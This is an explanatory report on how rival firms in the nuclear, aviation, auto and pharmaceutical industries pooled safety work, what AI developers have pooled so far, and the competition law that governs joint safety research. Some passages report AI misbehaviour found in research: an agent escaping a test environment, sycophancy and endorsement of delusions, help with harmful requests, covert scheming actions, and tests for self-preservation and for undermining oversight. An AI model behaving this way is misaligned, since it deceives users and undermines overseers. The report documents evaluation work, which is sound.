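In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By the end of that year, the American utilities that ran nuclear plants had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, a non-profit that all of them joined. They pooled operating practices more than research, so the institute is a useful comparison for AI developers' security practices, which are hard for outsiders to value.

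The institute's solution is peer review. About every two years, a team that includes engineers from other utilities spends around two weeks at a plant, watching people work and asking questions. It then writes a confidential report and grades the plant from 1 to 5. The institute has also shared the grades with the utilities' chief executives at a private annual meeting, so the head of a badly run plant has had to face peers who knew its grade. Members also report equipment failures and mistakes, and the institute passes on the lessons.

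Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, an insurer that the utilities own together, requires its members to belong to the institute and has taken the grades into account when setting premiums. Under federal law, if an accident causes more damage than the plant's own insurance covers, every reactor operator has to contribute. The maximum contribution is now more than $100 million per reactor.

Peer pressure wasn't always enough. In 1987 the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute had criticised the plant's management privately for years with little effect. After the shutdown, it wrote a scathing letter to the owner's board, and the company's top executives soon left. The institute probably could not have achieved this without the shutdown.

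Plants became much more reliable. In 1980 the average American reactor had roughly seven unplanned automatic shutdowns and produced less than 60% of the electricity it could have. By the early 2000s, it had fewer than one a year and produced about 90%. The regulator also became stricter over this period, and stronger companies bought many plants, so the figures can't show how much of the improvement came from the institute.

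The utilities held back little from each other but kept the reports from the public. Publishing the reports might have made reviewers less frank, but keeping them confidential meant outsiders could not check whether the institute was too lenient. An AI safety body that relied on confidential reviews would face the same criticism.

AI developers share the utilities' fear that one company's accident will bring strict new rules for all of them. But in the institute's early years, most utilities sold electricity in separate areas, so they could help another plant without losing customers. Reviewers from a competing AI developer would return to work with knowledge that could help their employer win business.

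### Airlines and near misses

In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Dulles Airport after its crew misunderstood their clearance to approach, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made nearly the same mistake and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting system in 1976 and had NASA run it. Pilots report their mistakes to NASA, which removes identifying details before sharing the information. The FAA normally waives penalties for pilots who report an unintentional violation within ten days. Pilots are more willing to report to NASA because it has no power to punish them.

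Since 2007, airlines have also pooled data from flight recorders and staff reports. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, combines the data. Each airline can compare its own figures, such as how often its pilots make unstable landings, with the average for all participants, but it can't see another airline's figures. The FAA has agreed with the airlines not to use the data to punish them.

An industry and government safety group estimates that the risk of dying on an American commercial flight fell by 83% in the decade after 1998. Pooled flight recorder data can't explain much of this drop, since airlines began pooling it only near the end of the decade. Earlier reporting may have helped, as did better warning systems, aircraft and training.

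This arrangement largely avoids the valuation problem because nobody needs to set a price for each near miss. A near miss that seems trivial on its own may prove valuable when an analyst finds the same mistake at five airlines. An airline also loses little by reporting a near miss if competitors can't tell where it happened.

In the same way, a developer could learn from an account of how an AI agent got out of a test environment without knowing whose agent it was. But keeping the source secret would be much harder than it is for airlines, because there are only a few leading AI developers and the technical details would often identify the company.

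### The carmakers' smog agreement

In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the country's carmakers of working together to keep pollution controls off the market. The arrangements described so far had problems, but nobody seriously accused their members of suppressing a technology.

Under an agreement of 1 July 1955, made through their trade association, the carmakers let one another use their patents on pollution-control devices, while each company kept ownership of its own. They also seem to have shared technical knowledge. An appendix to the *Modified Final Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, 1982) lists dozens of reports they exchanged, including papers by General Motors and Ford on capturing fuel vapour and one by Toyota on catalytic converters.

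The Justice Department said the purpose of the carmakers' agreement was to avoid competing. Its suit alleged a conspiracy from 1953 to 1969 to prevent and delay the use of pollution controls, according to The Pop History Dig. Time reported the claim that the carmakers had adopted one type of device only because companies outside the industry had developed similar ones. The suit also accused them of using the agreement to limit what they paid outsiders for patents. The carmakers denied wrongdoing, and Chrysler said the charges would discourage joint work on pollution.

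No court decided who was right. A grand jury had investigated for eighteen months without charging anyone, according to *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, 1970). The carmakers then settled without admitting liability. In a later lawsuit for damages, *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution*, the plaintiffs conceded that proving a specific delay was not part of their case. The allegation is plausible, but the evidence doesn't establish whether the agreement delayed pollution controls or, if it did, for how long.

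Such an agreement could slow research even if nobody intended it to, because companies that must share every finding but set their own budgets have less reason to do research, as in the spillover model. Carmakers also had a reason to avoid being the first to build a working device, because regulators would then know they could require one on every car.

The settlement at first barred the carmakers from sharing confidential information about their emission controls, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc* (1982). The 1982 judgment was less strict, allowing lawful joint research but still prohibiting agreements to delay pollution controls. It required the carmakers to send the Justice Department a copy of any agreement that covered future patents, restricted publicity about research or provided for joint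 valuation of outsiders' patents.

Joint valuation is a particular concern for a safety consortium. If several developers evaluated a start-up's technique together, they would save on testing and reduce the valuation problem. But they could also agree on a low price, and the start-up would have nobody else to sell to. The consortium could avoid this by sharing the test results with its members and leaving each to make its own offer.

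AI developers face the same temptation as the carmakers to hold back on safety, because a company that proves an expensive safeguard works gives regulators a reason to require it of everyone. The European Commission later penalised German carmakers for agreeing not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust. But AI developers have a stronger commercial reason to improve safety, because a model that deceives its users directly harms the people who pay for it, while smog harmed the general public.

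### Ten drug companies and a shared model

From 2019 to 2022, the MELLODDY project let ten drug companies benefit from each other's secret data without seeing them. The companies had spent decades measuring how molecules behave in laboratory tests. These measurements can be used to train a model to predict which new molecules are worth making, but most were trade secrets. *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery* (Oldenhof, Ács and colleagues, 2022) describes how the companies trained a model together. An EU-backed programme helped pay for the project.

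The ten companies used federated learning, in which each company trains a shared model on its own computers and sends out only the resulting changes to the model. The project's model had two parts. All ten companies trained the first part, called the trunk, which learned general features of molecules. Each company then added a private second part, called the head, which used those features to predict the results of its own laboratory tests. No company saw another's head or learned which tests it predicted.

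Sending only the changes can still reveal secret data. An attacker who saw one company's changes could tell with more than 90% accuracy whether that company had used a particular molecule, which might reveal its business plans. The companies therefore added random numbers that cancelled out in the total. For example, if one company's change is 3 and another's is 5, the first can add 40 and the second subtract 40. They send 43 and −35, which still add up to 8, but neither number reveals the original change. The companies also used a secret number to hide the total from the central server.

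An outside firm audited the system, and at least three companies had to review every later change to the code. All ten companies had to take part in every round, because if one left, the others could compare the model before and after and work out what that company's data had contributed.

The project's results paper, *MELLODDY* (2022), reports that the data covered more than 2.6 billion measurements and 21 million molecules. According to Oldenhof and colleagues, the joint models slightly outperformed all ten companies' own models. They typically closed 4% of the gap between a company's own model and a perfect score when classifying molecules as active or inactive, and 2% when predicting how strong the activity was. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, a 2026 review, puts the companies' original classification scores at 0.6 to 0.8, where 1 is perfect, so a score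 of 0.70 would rise to about 0.71.

The range of molecules for which the models could make confident predictions grew by about 10% (12% according to the review). The gains were larger for tests of safety and of how the body processes a drug. Adding data kept improving the predictions, but each addition helped less than the one before.

The project largely solved the disclosure paradox for data. Each company could test both the joint model and its own model on measurements it had set aside, and see how much it had gained without anyone first having to reveal data or agree on their value.

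But the project could not reward companies for contributing good data, because the method that hid each company's contribution also made that contribution hard to measure. The obvious way to value a company's data is to train one model with them and another without, but much the same comparison would let the other companies learn about the data. Oldenhof and colleagues say that calculating each partner's contribution privately is still largely unexplored.

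Companies that contributed more data seem to have gained less. "If you put a lot of data in, you didn't get much out," Andrew Buchanan, a former AstraZeneca scientist, says in *Pharma Learns to Share as Their AI Demands More Data* (Amsen, 2026). This makes sense if returns to data diminish, because a company with a large collection has already made most of the easy gains. It could also lead to adverse selection, since the companies with the most to offer have the least reason to join.

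Later projects have tried to deal with this in different ways. The drug company Eli Lilly interviews applicants to its TuneLab programme about the quality of their science, and by April 2026 it had accepted about 50 of more than 600. Apheris, which sells federated-learning software, says that a model trained by five companies did better than any single company's version, though it has a commercial interest in the claim. AstraZeneca and others have joined Ligand-AI, which creates new data and publishes them. The partners start from an empty data set, so nobody has to value existing secrets.

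AI developers could use the same method to train a shared misuse classifier. Each has private records of harmful requests, which would probably be more useful together. The trunk would learn the general signs of misuse, and each developer's head would apply its own rules. The developers would have to check that nobody was feeding in bad examples. Oldenhof and colleagues thought sabotage unlikely because a saboteur would also end up with a worse model, but a developer that relied on other safeguards might accept a worse classifier.

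AI developers' records of misuse are like the drug companies' measurements in MELLODDY, because each developer can use its own records to check what it gains from pooling. The comparison doesn't hold for methods of training models not to deceive, because developers want to keep the training procedure itself secret. MELLODDY kept the data secret but let all ten companies see the training code.

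## What AI developers have pooled so far

AI developers have pooled threat information, tests, software tools and money for outside research, and have started to work on common safety standards. None of the largest developers is known to have set up a jointly owned company for safety research with a rival. Their existing arrangements don't require members to share their best methods of training a model not to deceive.

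### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The forum is an American non-profit trade association that its members fund and control. Its staff organise workshops and publish reports on subjects such as testing models for dangerous biological knowledge. The reports mostly set out practices the members already agree on, so they reveal little about any one company's methods.

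In March 2025 the forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about flaws that let people get round a model's safeguards, threats such as attempts to break into a developer's systems, and new capabilities that could endanger the public. The first two kinds of information resemble ordinary threat reports, which largely avoid the valuation problem.

New capabilities are more sensitive, because a company that reports one also tells its rivals what its research has achieved. Oxley and Sampson considered such leakage almost unavoidable in joint research. A member can limit it by waiting to report a capability until it is about to release the model, but the warning is then less useful. The forum has published little about what members have exchanged, so outsiders can't tell whether members delay their reports or whether any exchange has prevented harm.

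The forum's best-known use is detecting distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of a better one. Bloomberg reported in April 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the forum to share signs that Chinese companies were copying their models this way. Someone who spreads requests evenly over three companies looks only a third as active to each, so the companies can detect more copying by comparing records. Bloomberg also reported that uncertainty about competition law limited what they told each other.

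All three companies lose customers to cheap copies of their models, so they have a commercial reason to cooperate against distillation that they don't have for most safety research. Copying is also a safety problem if the copy lacks the original's safeguards, but the companies would probably have worked together to prevent it anyway. The episode shows that rivals can share information through the forum, but it gives little evidence about whether they would share something that gave one of them an advantage.

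### Money for outside researchers

The forum also started the AI Safety Fund, which pays researchers outside the companies. The four founding members and several philanthropists announced it in October 2023 with a little over $10 million. Its grants have funded work on subjects including biological risks, cybersecurity and the testing of AI agents. The initial funding was small for companies of this size. SEMATECH, the chipmakers' consortium, spent more than twenty times as much in 1991.

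The UK's AI Security Institute runs a larger fund, the Alignment Project. It is a government grant programme, not a company, and the institute runs the selection. Researchers can receive computing power as well as money. The fund opened in July 2025 with £15 million from the British government and other backers, including Anthropic, Amazon's cloud business, Canada's AI safety institute and several charities. Microsoft and OpenAI, which gave £5.6 million, joined in February 2026, bringing the total to £27 million. The institute then announced the first 60 projects, in eight countries.

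Pooling money avoids the valuation problem, since everyone knows what a pound is worth and nobody has to disclose a technique. The research it pays for doesn't exist yet, so no contributor knows more than the others about how good it will be. The research also doesn't threaten any company's lead, because everyone can read the results at the same time.

Developers that pay nothing can also read the results, so each company has a reason to let others pay. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, and other contributors gave almost four times as much. But if they would have paid anyway, OpenAI's money added only £5.6 million of research, and its rivals share the benefit. OpenAI must have expected some other return, as a developer does when it publishes its research.

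The grants don't give university researchers access to the training data or unwritten know-how behind a leading model. They are well suited to theory, experiments on small open models and new ways of testing, but they can't combine two developers' existing techniques. Most of the 60 projects are too recent to judge.

### When Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models

In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their own safety tests on the other's models. They published the results on 27 August. The companies did this by agreement, without setting up a new organisation or a shared budget.

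Each company tested the other's models through the interface that ordinary software developers use. Both companies relaxed some external safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous conversations, because these would have interfered with the tests. Neither company shared its model weights or explained how it had trained its models.

Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini for flattery, willingness to help with misuse, attempts to preserve themselves and attempts to undermine oversight. It found that o3 behaved at least as well as Anthropic's models in most tests. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more willing than Claude to help simulated users with clearly harmful requests, such as planning an attack. Except for o3, both companies' models flattered users to a worrying degree, and some endorsed the beliefs of users who seemed delusional.

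OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 were very good at following a business customer's instructions when a user tried to override them, but worse than its own o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks. On questions designed to provoke made-up answers, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time, while OpenAI's models answered more questions and got more wrong. Sonnet 4 and o3 had the lowest scheming rates overall in OpenAI's tests.

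Both companies warned against reading the results as a ranking. Each knew its own models better than the other's and had spent years fitting its tests to them. The tested models were also no longer the newest, since Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI had released GPT-5 by the time the results came out.

A company could have learned some of this alone, since anyone can buy access to a rival's models. The agreement also gave each company permission to test the other's models, relaxed safeguards for the tests, and a chance to discuss surprising results with the models' developers. Each company probably benefited most from tests that its own researchers had not designed, because a team that overlooks a fault when training a model is likely to overlook it again when writing the tests. The tradeoff between declining to answer and answering wrongly is also easier to see when two companies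 have made different choices about it.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI learned how to reproduce the other's successes. Anthropic found that o3 resisted sycophancy, but couldn't tell from its tests which part of OpenAI's training was responsible. Good scores on a rival's tests also don't rule out serious faults. o3 was among the best-behaved models in the exercise, yet OpenAI and Apollo Research found it taking covert actions in their study of scheming.

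Mutual testing could still help two developers agree on a price. In the worked example, the owner of a good technique would sell it for no less than 70. Suppose a developer with a good technique has an 80% chance of doing well on its rival's tests, and a developer with a poor one has a 40% chance. If the developer does well, the probability that its technique is good rises from one half to two thirds. The rival would then pay up to ⅔ × 100 + ⅓ × 20 = 73, which is just enough to buy a good technique. For real models the evidence would be weaker, because many techniques together shape each model's behaviour.

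The exercise also showed that developers can keep cooperating on safety during a commercial dispute. Wired reported in August 2025 that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude, accusing it of breaking the terms of service. Anthropic said OpenAI could still use Claude for comparisons and safety tests.

In September 2026, Elon Musk proposed making such exercises routine, with competing developers testing one another's models before release, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). This would catch faults before customers encountered them. The 2025 exercise could not do so because the models were already on sale. However, a rival would also learn what a company was about to release and how good it was. A developer might accept this if an information barrier separated the testers from the rest of their company, or it might prefer to let an outside organisation run the rival's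 tests.

### Shared tests and tools

MLCommons is a non-profit engineering consortium that began by measuring how fast computers train and run AI models. Its members are companies, universities and other organisations, which build the tests in working groups. In December 2024 it released AILuminate, a safety test that sends a chatbot thousands of requests in 12 categories of harm, such as violent crime, child sexual exploitation and self-harm. Other models classify each answer as safe or unsafe. The chatbot's grade, from poor to excellent, depends mostly on how its rate of unsafe answers compares with a reference system's.

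MLCommons, a neutral party, publishes some of the test prompts for its AILuminate benchmark so developers can practice, and keeps the rest secret. The benchmark gives competitors comparable grades without requiring them to disclose their techniques. But its first version used only single-prompt exchanges, which are a poor way to find deception in an agent that works for hours.

ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools) is a non-profit that pools software. It maintains free tools that help online services detect and review harmful material, including images of child abuse. It launched at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 with backing from OpenAI, Google, the chat service Discord, the games company Roblox and several foundations. It had raised about $27 million for its first four years. OpenAI worked with ROOST on gpt-oss-safeguard, the open-weight classifiers.

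Large companies lose little by giving away this software because they don't compete on their systems for reviewing abuse reports. They also have reason to share it, since a small service without such tools attracts offenders whom everyone would like to stop. Like Ford and General Motors in their crash-warning partnership, the members agreed on shared equipment and kept their products to themselves.

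### From Hassabis's proposal to the Standards Authority

The most ambitious plan is for a US-led standards body that would vet the most capable models before release and slow the industry down if necessary. Demis Hassabis, then Google DeepMind's chief executive, called for it on 14 July 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*). The body could be a partnership between government and industry, or a form of industry self-regulation.

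Hassabis's example was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which writes and enforces rules for American brokers and licenses the people who sell securities. Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) describes it as a private non-profit funded by its members' fees and overseen by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency that can overrule it. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to belong to FINRA, so it has power even over companies that would rather not join.

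The Trump administration was interested at first. Within a week, Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported that the administration was considering an independent regulator with industry input. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had formed a working group that met several times between July and early September, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】Anthropic、OpenAI及Google擬合作成立AI產業安全標準機構* (2026), so the talks began before Dario Amodei's September essay calling for a slower pace.

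The government then stepped back from the plan. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李), which relays The Information's reporting, says the order stalled after Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, publicly opposed it. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government went any further. Altman had already said that the leading developers would have to set up such a body even without government support.

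The three companies provisionally call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. According to 李, it would support outside testing of models before release, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, spell out how developers should carry out promises they have already made, and certify independent auditors. The working group had not decided whether the authority should test models itself. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some testing, but some members of the group thought it lacked the resources to keep up.

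The working group was also considering candidates for senior posts, including Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to Trump; Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden; and the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice. Possible scientific advisers were Beth Barnes, who founded the testing organisation METR, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Some of these people had not yet been approached. ETV Bharat reported that the companies had contacted Krishnan and Prabhakar.

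The September plan is weaker than Hassabis's proposal because no government agency backs it and its reported functions don't include the power to slow the industry down. Stan notes that nobody has specified what enforcement powers it would have. A member that disliked a ruling could presumably resign and keep selling its models, whereas a broker that left FINRA could not keep doing business as a broker.

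The plan would pool rules and auditors, not techniques. Certified auditors could still make techniques easier to trade, because they could run the audits that a licence fee might depend on. Developers would have to extend the auditors' work from checking whether a company has kept its promises to measuring how much a training method reduces deception.

### Meta's refusal and the position of smaller developers

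According to Fladgate, Zuckerberg argues that developers already have strong incentives to move at a safe pace without coordination. Huang said in September that safety is an engineering problem for companies to solve themselves, and that regulation could slow innovation, ETV Bharat reported.

Zuckerberg's argument is stronger for faults that mainly hurt a company's own customers, who can leave, than for accidents that mostly hurt other people or other developers. Meta also has its own reasons to be wary, because three competitors are designing the authority and Meta would have had little say in rules that might later apply to it.

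李 reports that Meta and many developers of open-source models would probably not face evaluation in the first round. They could face it later if their models passed a capability threshold, which the authority would set. Some people in the industry fear that this would create a barrier to entry, especially for open-source developers, who might struggle to help write the standards. An audit that costs every developer the same is a much heavier burden for a small one. A rule that depends on the developer being able to monitor or withdraw its model is also harder to meet once anyone can download the model.

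If the threshold covers only the few most capable models, most small companies would avoid the cost, but the developer of a capable open model could also avoid it by refusing to join. The companies could answer part of the objection by giving smaller developers and independent researchers seats on the board. They had not settled the membership rules in September. Amodei's request for a narrow antitrust waiver raised the same worry that the leading companies were protecting themselves.

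One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes set up a new body mainly to answer public concern, and that the body may not solve the problem. Three of the forum's founders are now planning a second organisation with overlapping aims, which suggests that the forum had not given them standards they considered strong enough. This is not quite a failure on the forum's own terms, because it was never meant to enforce standards.

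### Its status in December 2026

The Standards Authority was still a plan in early December 2026. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026).

None of the three companies has announced the authority's launch, and no major outlet is known to have reported one. One news aggregator stated that the authority had formally launched in October, but it probably mistook the plan for a launch. In November, OpenAI was still calling on developers to agree on common safety standards. The companies could still meet their target of early 2027.

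### The Paris call and the White House accord

While the three companies were planning their own body, several developers made promises alongside governments. On 9 November 2026 France's president, Emmanuel Macron, gathered signatures for a declaration known as the Paris Call for AI safety and security. *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026) lists nine countries, including France, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan, and nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral AI. Google, Meta and xAI are not on the list.

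Sabah's *Ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri birleşti! Yapay zekaya karşı 3 kritik hamle* (2026) reports a slightly different list from the Canadian prime minister's office. This list adds the Japanese company Sakana AI and four organisations outside industry but leaves out Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The declaration remained open to new signatories, so the lists may have been compiled hours apart.

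The signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository, which "could encompass" methods for attacking a model to find its faults, test tools, risk assessments and the results of stress tests. They also agreed to work on a common framework for evaluating models. Developers promised to build ways to shut down their models, including during training and internal use.

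The commitment on incidents is more cautious. The signatories recognise the value of sharing timely information about serious cyber incidents and loss of control, including directly between AI companies, and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. The text sets no deadlines or penalties and doesn't specify who decides which findings are sensitive. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the call lacks means of enforcement, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

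If the repository is created, it would mainly help with testing, and the signatories would have to leave out some test questions so that models couldn't learn them. The suggested contents don't include methods for training a model not to deceive.

The American arrangement involves even less pooling. Under the accord that six companies signed at the White House on 29 September, each company sets up its own internal controls, a team to run them and an independent board committee, and hires an outside auditor. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* explains that each company chooses its own auditor, which needs no government licence. The institute approves of this flexibility and points out that the Federal Trade Commission might be able to punish a company that broke a public promise.

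The signatories met officials again on 3 December. They agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Meta's signing is consistent with its rejection of coordination, because the accord leaves each company responsible for itself and requires no company to show a rival anything. But if six auditors use six different methods, nobody will be able to compare their findings. The Standards Authority's planned functions include setting a common standard for auditors, which would solve this problem.

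The next day at Buckingham Palace, several developers backed another set of principles, under which developers and the businesses that deploy their models should share responsibility for foreseeable harms. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) reports that these principles are not meant to shape a future regulatory system.

### Why none of these is a joint venture

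The table shows who controls each arrangement and what the companies put into it.

| Arrangement | Legal form | Who controls it | What the companies put in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Non-profit trade association | Its members | Fees and threat information |
| Alignment Project | Government grant programme | UK AI Security Institute | Money and computing power |
| Anthropic and OpenAI's mutual tests | Agreement between two companies | Each company, for its own tests | Access to models |
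| MLCommons | Non-profit consortium | Its members | Engineers' time and fees |
| ROOST | Non-profit | Its own board | Money and software |
| Standards Authority | Not yet founded | Undecided | Work on standards |
| Paris Call | Declaration | Nobody | Promises to publish findings |
| White House accord | Voluntary commitments | Each company separately | Nothing shared |

MLCommons comes closest to a research joint venture, because its members do technical work together and a separate organisation owns the result. But members hold no equity in that organisation and can't divide its assets when they leave, so they lack the incentives that come from owning a share of the venture's value. They also don't make the staged exchanges of techniques that Balakrishnan and Koza's theory relies on.

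Developers have publicly explained what they chose but not why they didn't form a joint venture. Anthropic and OpenAI presented their exercise as a way to find faults that a company's own tests might miss. Altman wants common requirements because he thinks the public should be able to trust developers to act responsibly. These reasons, like Zuckerberg's reasons for opposing coordination, concern common tests and standards and have little to do with shared ownership of research.

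The companies have pooled threat reports, tests, filtering software and money, but have kept back their methods for training their most capable models. This fits the valuation problem well.

Other explanations fit almost as well. A developer may expect its own researchers, or AI agents working for them, to find an equivalent method soon. It may think its rivals' methods wouldn't work on its models. A joint venture also takes months to negotiate, and in the summer of 2025 both companies had released newer models before they published two months of test results. Outside pressure has probably mattered too, since governments and the public have asked for tests, audits and incident reports, but nobody has pressed the companies to merge their training research.

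The companies' next steps could help show which of these explanations is right. If value is the main obstacle, two developers might start with a small trial in which a neutral evaluator applies one company's method to the other's model. If competition law is the main obstacle, they would probably share more once they have clear permission. If neither a trial nor permission leads to deeper sharing, the most likely explanation is that they don't want their rivals' techniques enough to share their own in exchange.

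## Competition law and joint safety research

American and European competition law both allow rivals to do most of what a joint safety research venture would need, including running experiments together, sharing staff and licensing the results. The legal risk rises sharply if the partners also agree on when to release their models or how much safety work each will do outside the venture.

### How American law treats a research venture

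The Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements between competitors, such as price-fixing, without examining their effects. They judge most others under the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against benefits such as better products. A defendant that loses a private antitrust case normally pays three times the damage it caused, plus the plaintiff's legal costs.

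Congress relaxed these rules for joint research in 1984, when American companies feared falling behind Japan, and extended the law to joint production in 1993. Under what is now the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts must apply the rule of reason to a research joint venture and consider its effects on research as well as on products. If the partners have notified the government, a plaintiff who successfully sues over conduct covered by the notification recovers only actual damages, plus interest and legal costs.

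Suppose a venture between two developers unlawfully shut out a start-up that sells tests for deception, and the start-up lost $20 million. The start-up could normally recover $60 million plus legal costs. If the venture had notified the government, the start-up could recover $20 million plus interest and legal costs. A plaintiff whose claim was frivolous or brought in bad faith may have to pay the venture's legal costs.

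The Act defines a joint venture more broadly than economists do. It covers both a research contract between two developers and a consortium with dozens of members. The Act therefore gives developers no reason to prefer a jointly owned company over a looser arrangement.

The partners sign a written agreement and, within 90 days, notify both the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), naming the parties and describing the venture's nature and objectives. Within 30 days of being notified, one of the agencies publishes a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, naming the parties and describing their planned work in general terms. The parties can see the notice before it is published, and the rest of their filing stays confidential. They must report any change in membership within 90 days of the change. Publication doesn't mean the agencies have approved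 the venture, and they can still sue it.

MLCommons, the consortium behind the AILuminate safety test, notified the government in 2020 and has filed updates as its membership changed. Two developers could file their own notification within weeks of signing an agreement. The limit on damages applies only to the work covered by the notification, so they would have to describe their objectives broadly enough to include later work.

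### What the Act leaves out

The Act excludes several activities from its definition of a joint venture. The table applies the definition and the exclusions to a safety venture.

| Activity | Does the Act cover it? |
|---|---|
| Joint experiments on new safety techniques | Yes |
| Building and running shared tests | Yes |
| Exchanging research findings | Yes |
| Licensing techniques that the venture develops | Yes |
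| Exchanging prices, costs or marketing plans | Only if the venture reasonably needs them |
| Requiring parents to share techniques they developed elsewhere | Probably not |
| Barring parents from doing their own safety research | Only if reasonably needed to prevent misuse of the venture's secrets |
| Agreeing when the parents will release their own models | No |

The Act doesn't cover agreements that require partners to share inventions from outside the venture, unless this is reasonably needed to protect the partners' secrets. This exclusion is awkward for a venture meant to combine what its partners already have. Staged contributions would consist largely of such inventions, so a court might decide that the limit on damages doesn't apply to that part of the agreement.

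This would not make the exchange unlawful, because courts normally judge such agreements by the rule of reason anyway. The parents could also argue that their contributions are part of the joint research, since the Act mentions proprietary information that a party has contributed. The safest design would probably let each parent decide whether to contribute the next part, while the venture does the testing and adaptation. Each parent would still have a reason to continue, because the other could threaten to stop exchanging.

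### Guidance that the agencies withdrew

For 24 years, companies could also consult guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which the Justice Department and the FTC issued in April 2000. The agencies said they would not normally challenge a research collaboration if at least three other independent companies had the assets and incentive to do closely similar research. A venture between Anthropic and OpenAI might have met this condition, with Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI as the other three.

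The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, saying they no longer reflected the case law or newer technology. Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner and now its chairman, voted against the withdrawal, partly because the agencies had no replacement. The agencies asked for public comments on new guidance in early 2026, but none is known to have appeared by early December. The withdrawal didn't change the law that courts apply, but it removed a test that company lawyers could use to reassure their clients.

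The 2014 statement by the US Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission on sharing cybersecurity information is still in effect. It offers good support for exchanging threat reports, but it doesn't clearly cover a method for training a model not to deceive, which is neither a threat signature nor a defense against intruders. According to Mondaq, the statement also doesn't settle whether developers may coordinate the pace of development, their models' capabilities or release dates.

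Developers that want a more specific answer can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter. They describe their plan, and the department says whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. Such a letter would suit a safety venture because the partners could submit the actual agreement. It would not stop a state or a private plaintiff from suing, though a court might find the department's reasoning persuasive.

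### The European exemption

The European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition unless their benefits meet certain conditions. Its research and development block exemption, in force since July 2023, presumes that a class of research agreements meets these conditions. Competing partners qualify only if their combined share is no more than 25% of the markets for the products and technologies that the research could improve or replace. Partners that don't compete face no such limit during the research.

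Two developers with 15% and 8% of a market would qualify, but two with 15% and 12% would not. Whether the largest AI developers qualify depends largely on how the European Commission defines the market. OpenAI alone probably has more than 25% of the market for consumer chatbots, though its share of models sold to businesses is likely smaller.

Partners above the limit can still work together, but they have to judge for themselves whether the agreement improves products or promotes technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts competition no more than necessary, and leaves enough competition in the market. A safety venture could make a good case on technical progress. The consumer test is harder to meet, because much of the benefit of safer AI goes to people who never buy the product. The Commission's guidelines count these wider benefits only if the product's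 customers are a substantial part of the group that benefits.

The exemption also requires that all partners have full access to the final results, for further research and for commercial use. If they plan to use the results separately, each must also have access to any of the others' existing know-how that it needs to do so, though the owner may charge a reasonable price. These terms reduce the risk of hold-up, because one partner can't withhold know-how that another needs to use the joint results.

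A clause that gives partners access to each other's existing know-how helps a venture qualify in Europe but may fall outside the limit on damages in the United States. Developers would need to limit the clause to know-how that the results depend on.

An agreement loses the whole exemption if it contains certain terms, whatever the partners' market shares. These terms include price fixing, most limits on output, and bans on a partner doing its own research in the same field after the joint work has ended. Two parent companies that promised never to compete with their joint venture in safety research would therefore lose the exemption.

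### Licences, publication and mergers

The table compares a research venture with the alternatives.

| Arrangement | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Research venture | Rule of reason, with only actual damages if notified | Exempt up to a 25% combined share if the partners compete; otherwise judged case by case |
| Licence | Usually rule of reason, with triple damages | Separate exemption for technology licences, traditionally up to a 20% combined share for competitors |
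| Publication by one company | Rarely a problem | Rarely a problem |
| Merger | Advance notice of large deals; the agencies can sue to block them | The Commission must approve large deals in advance |

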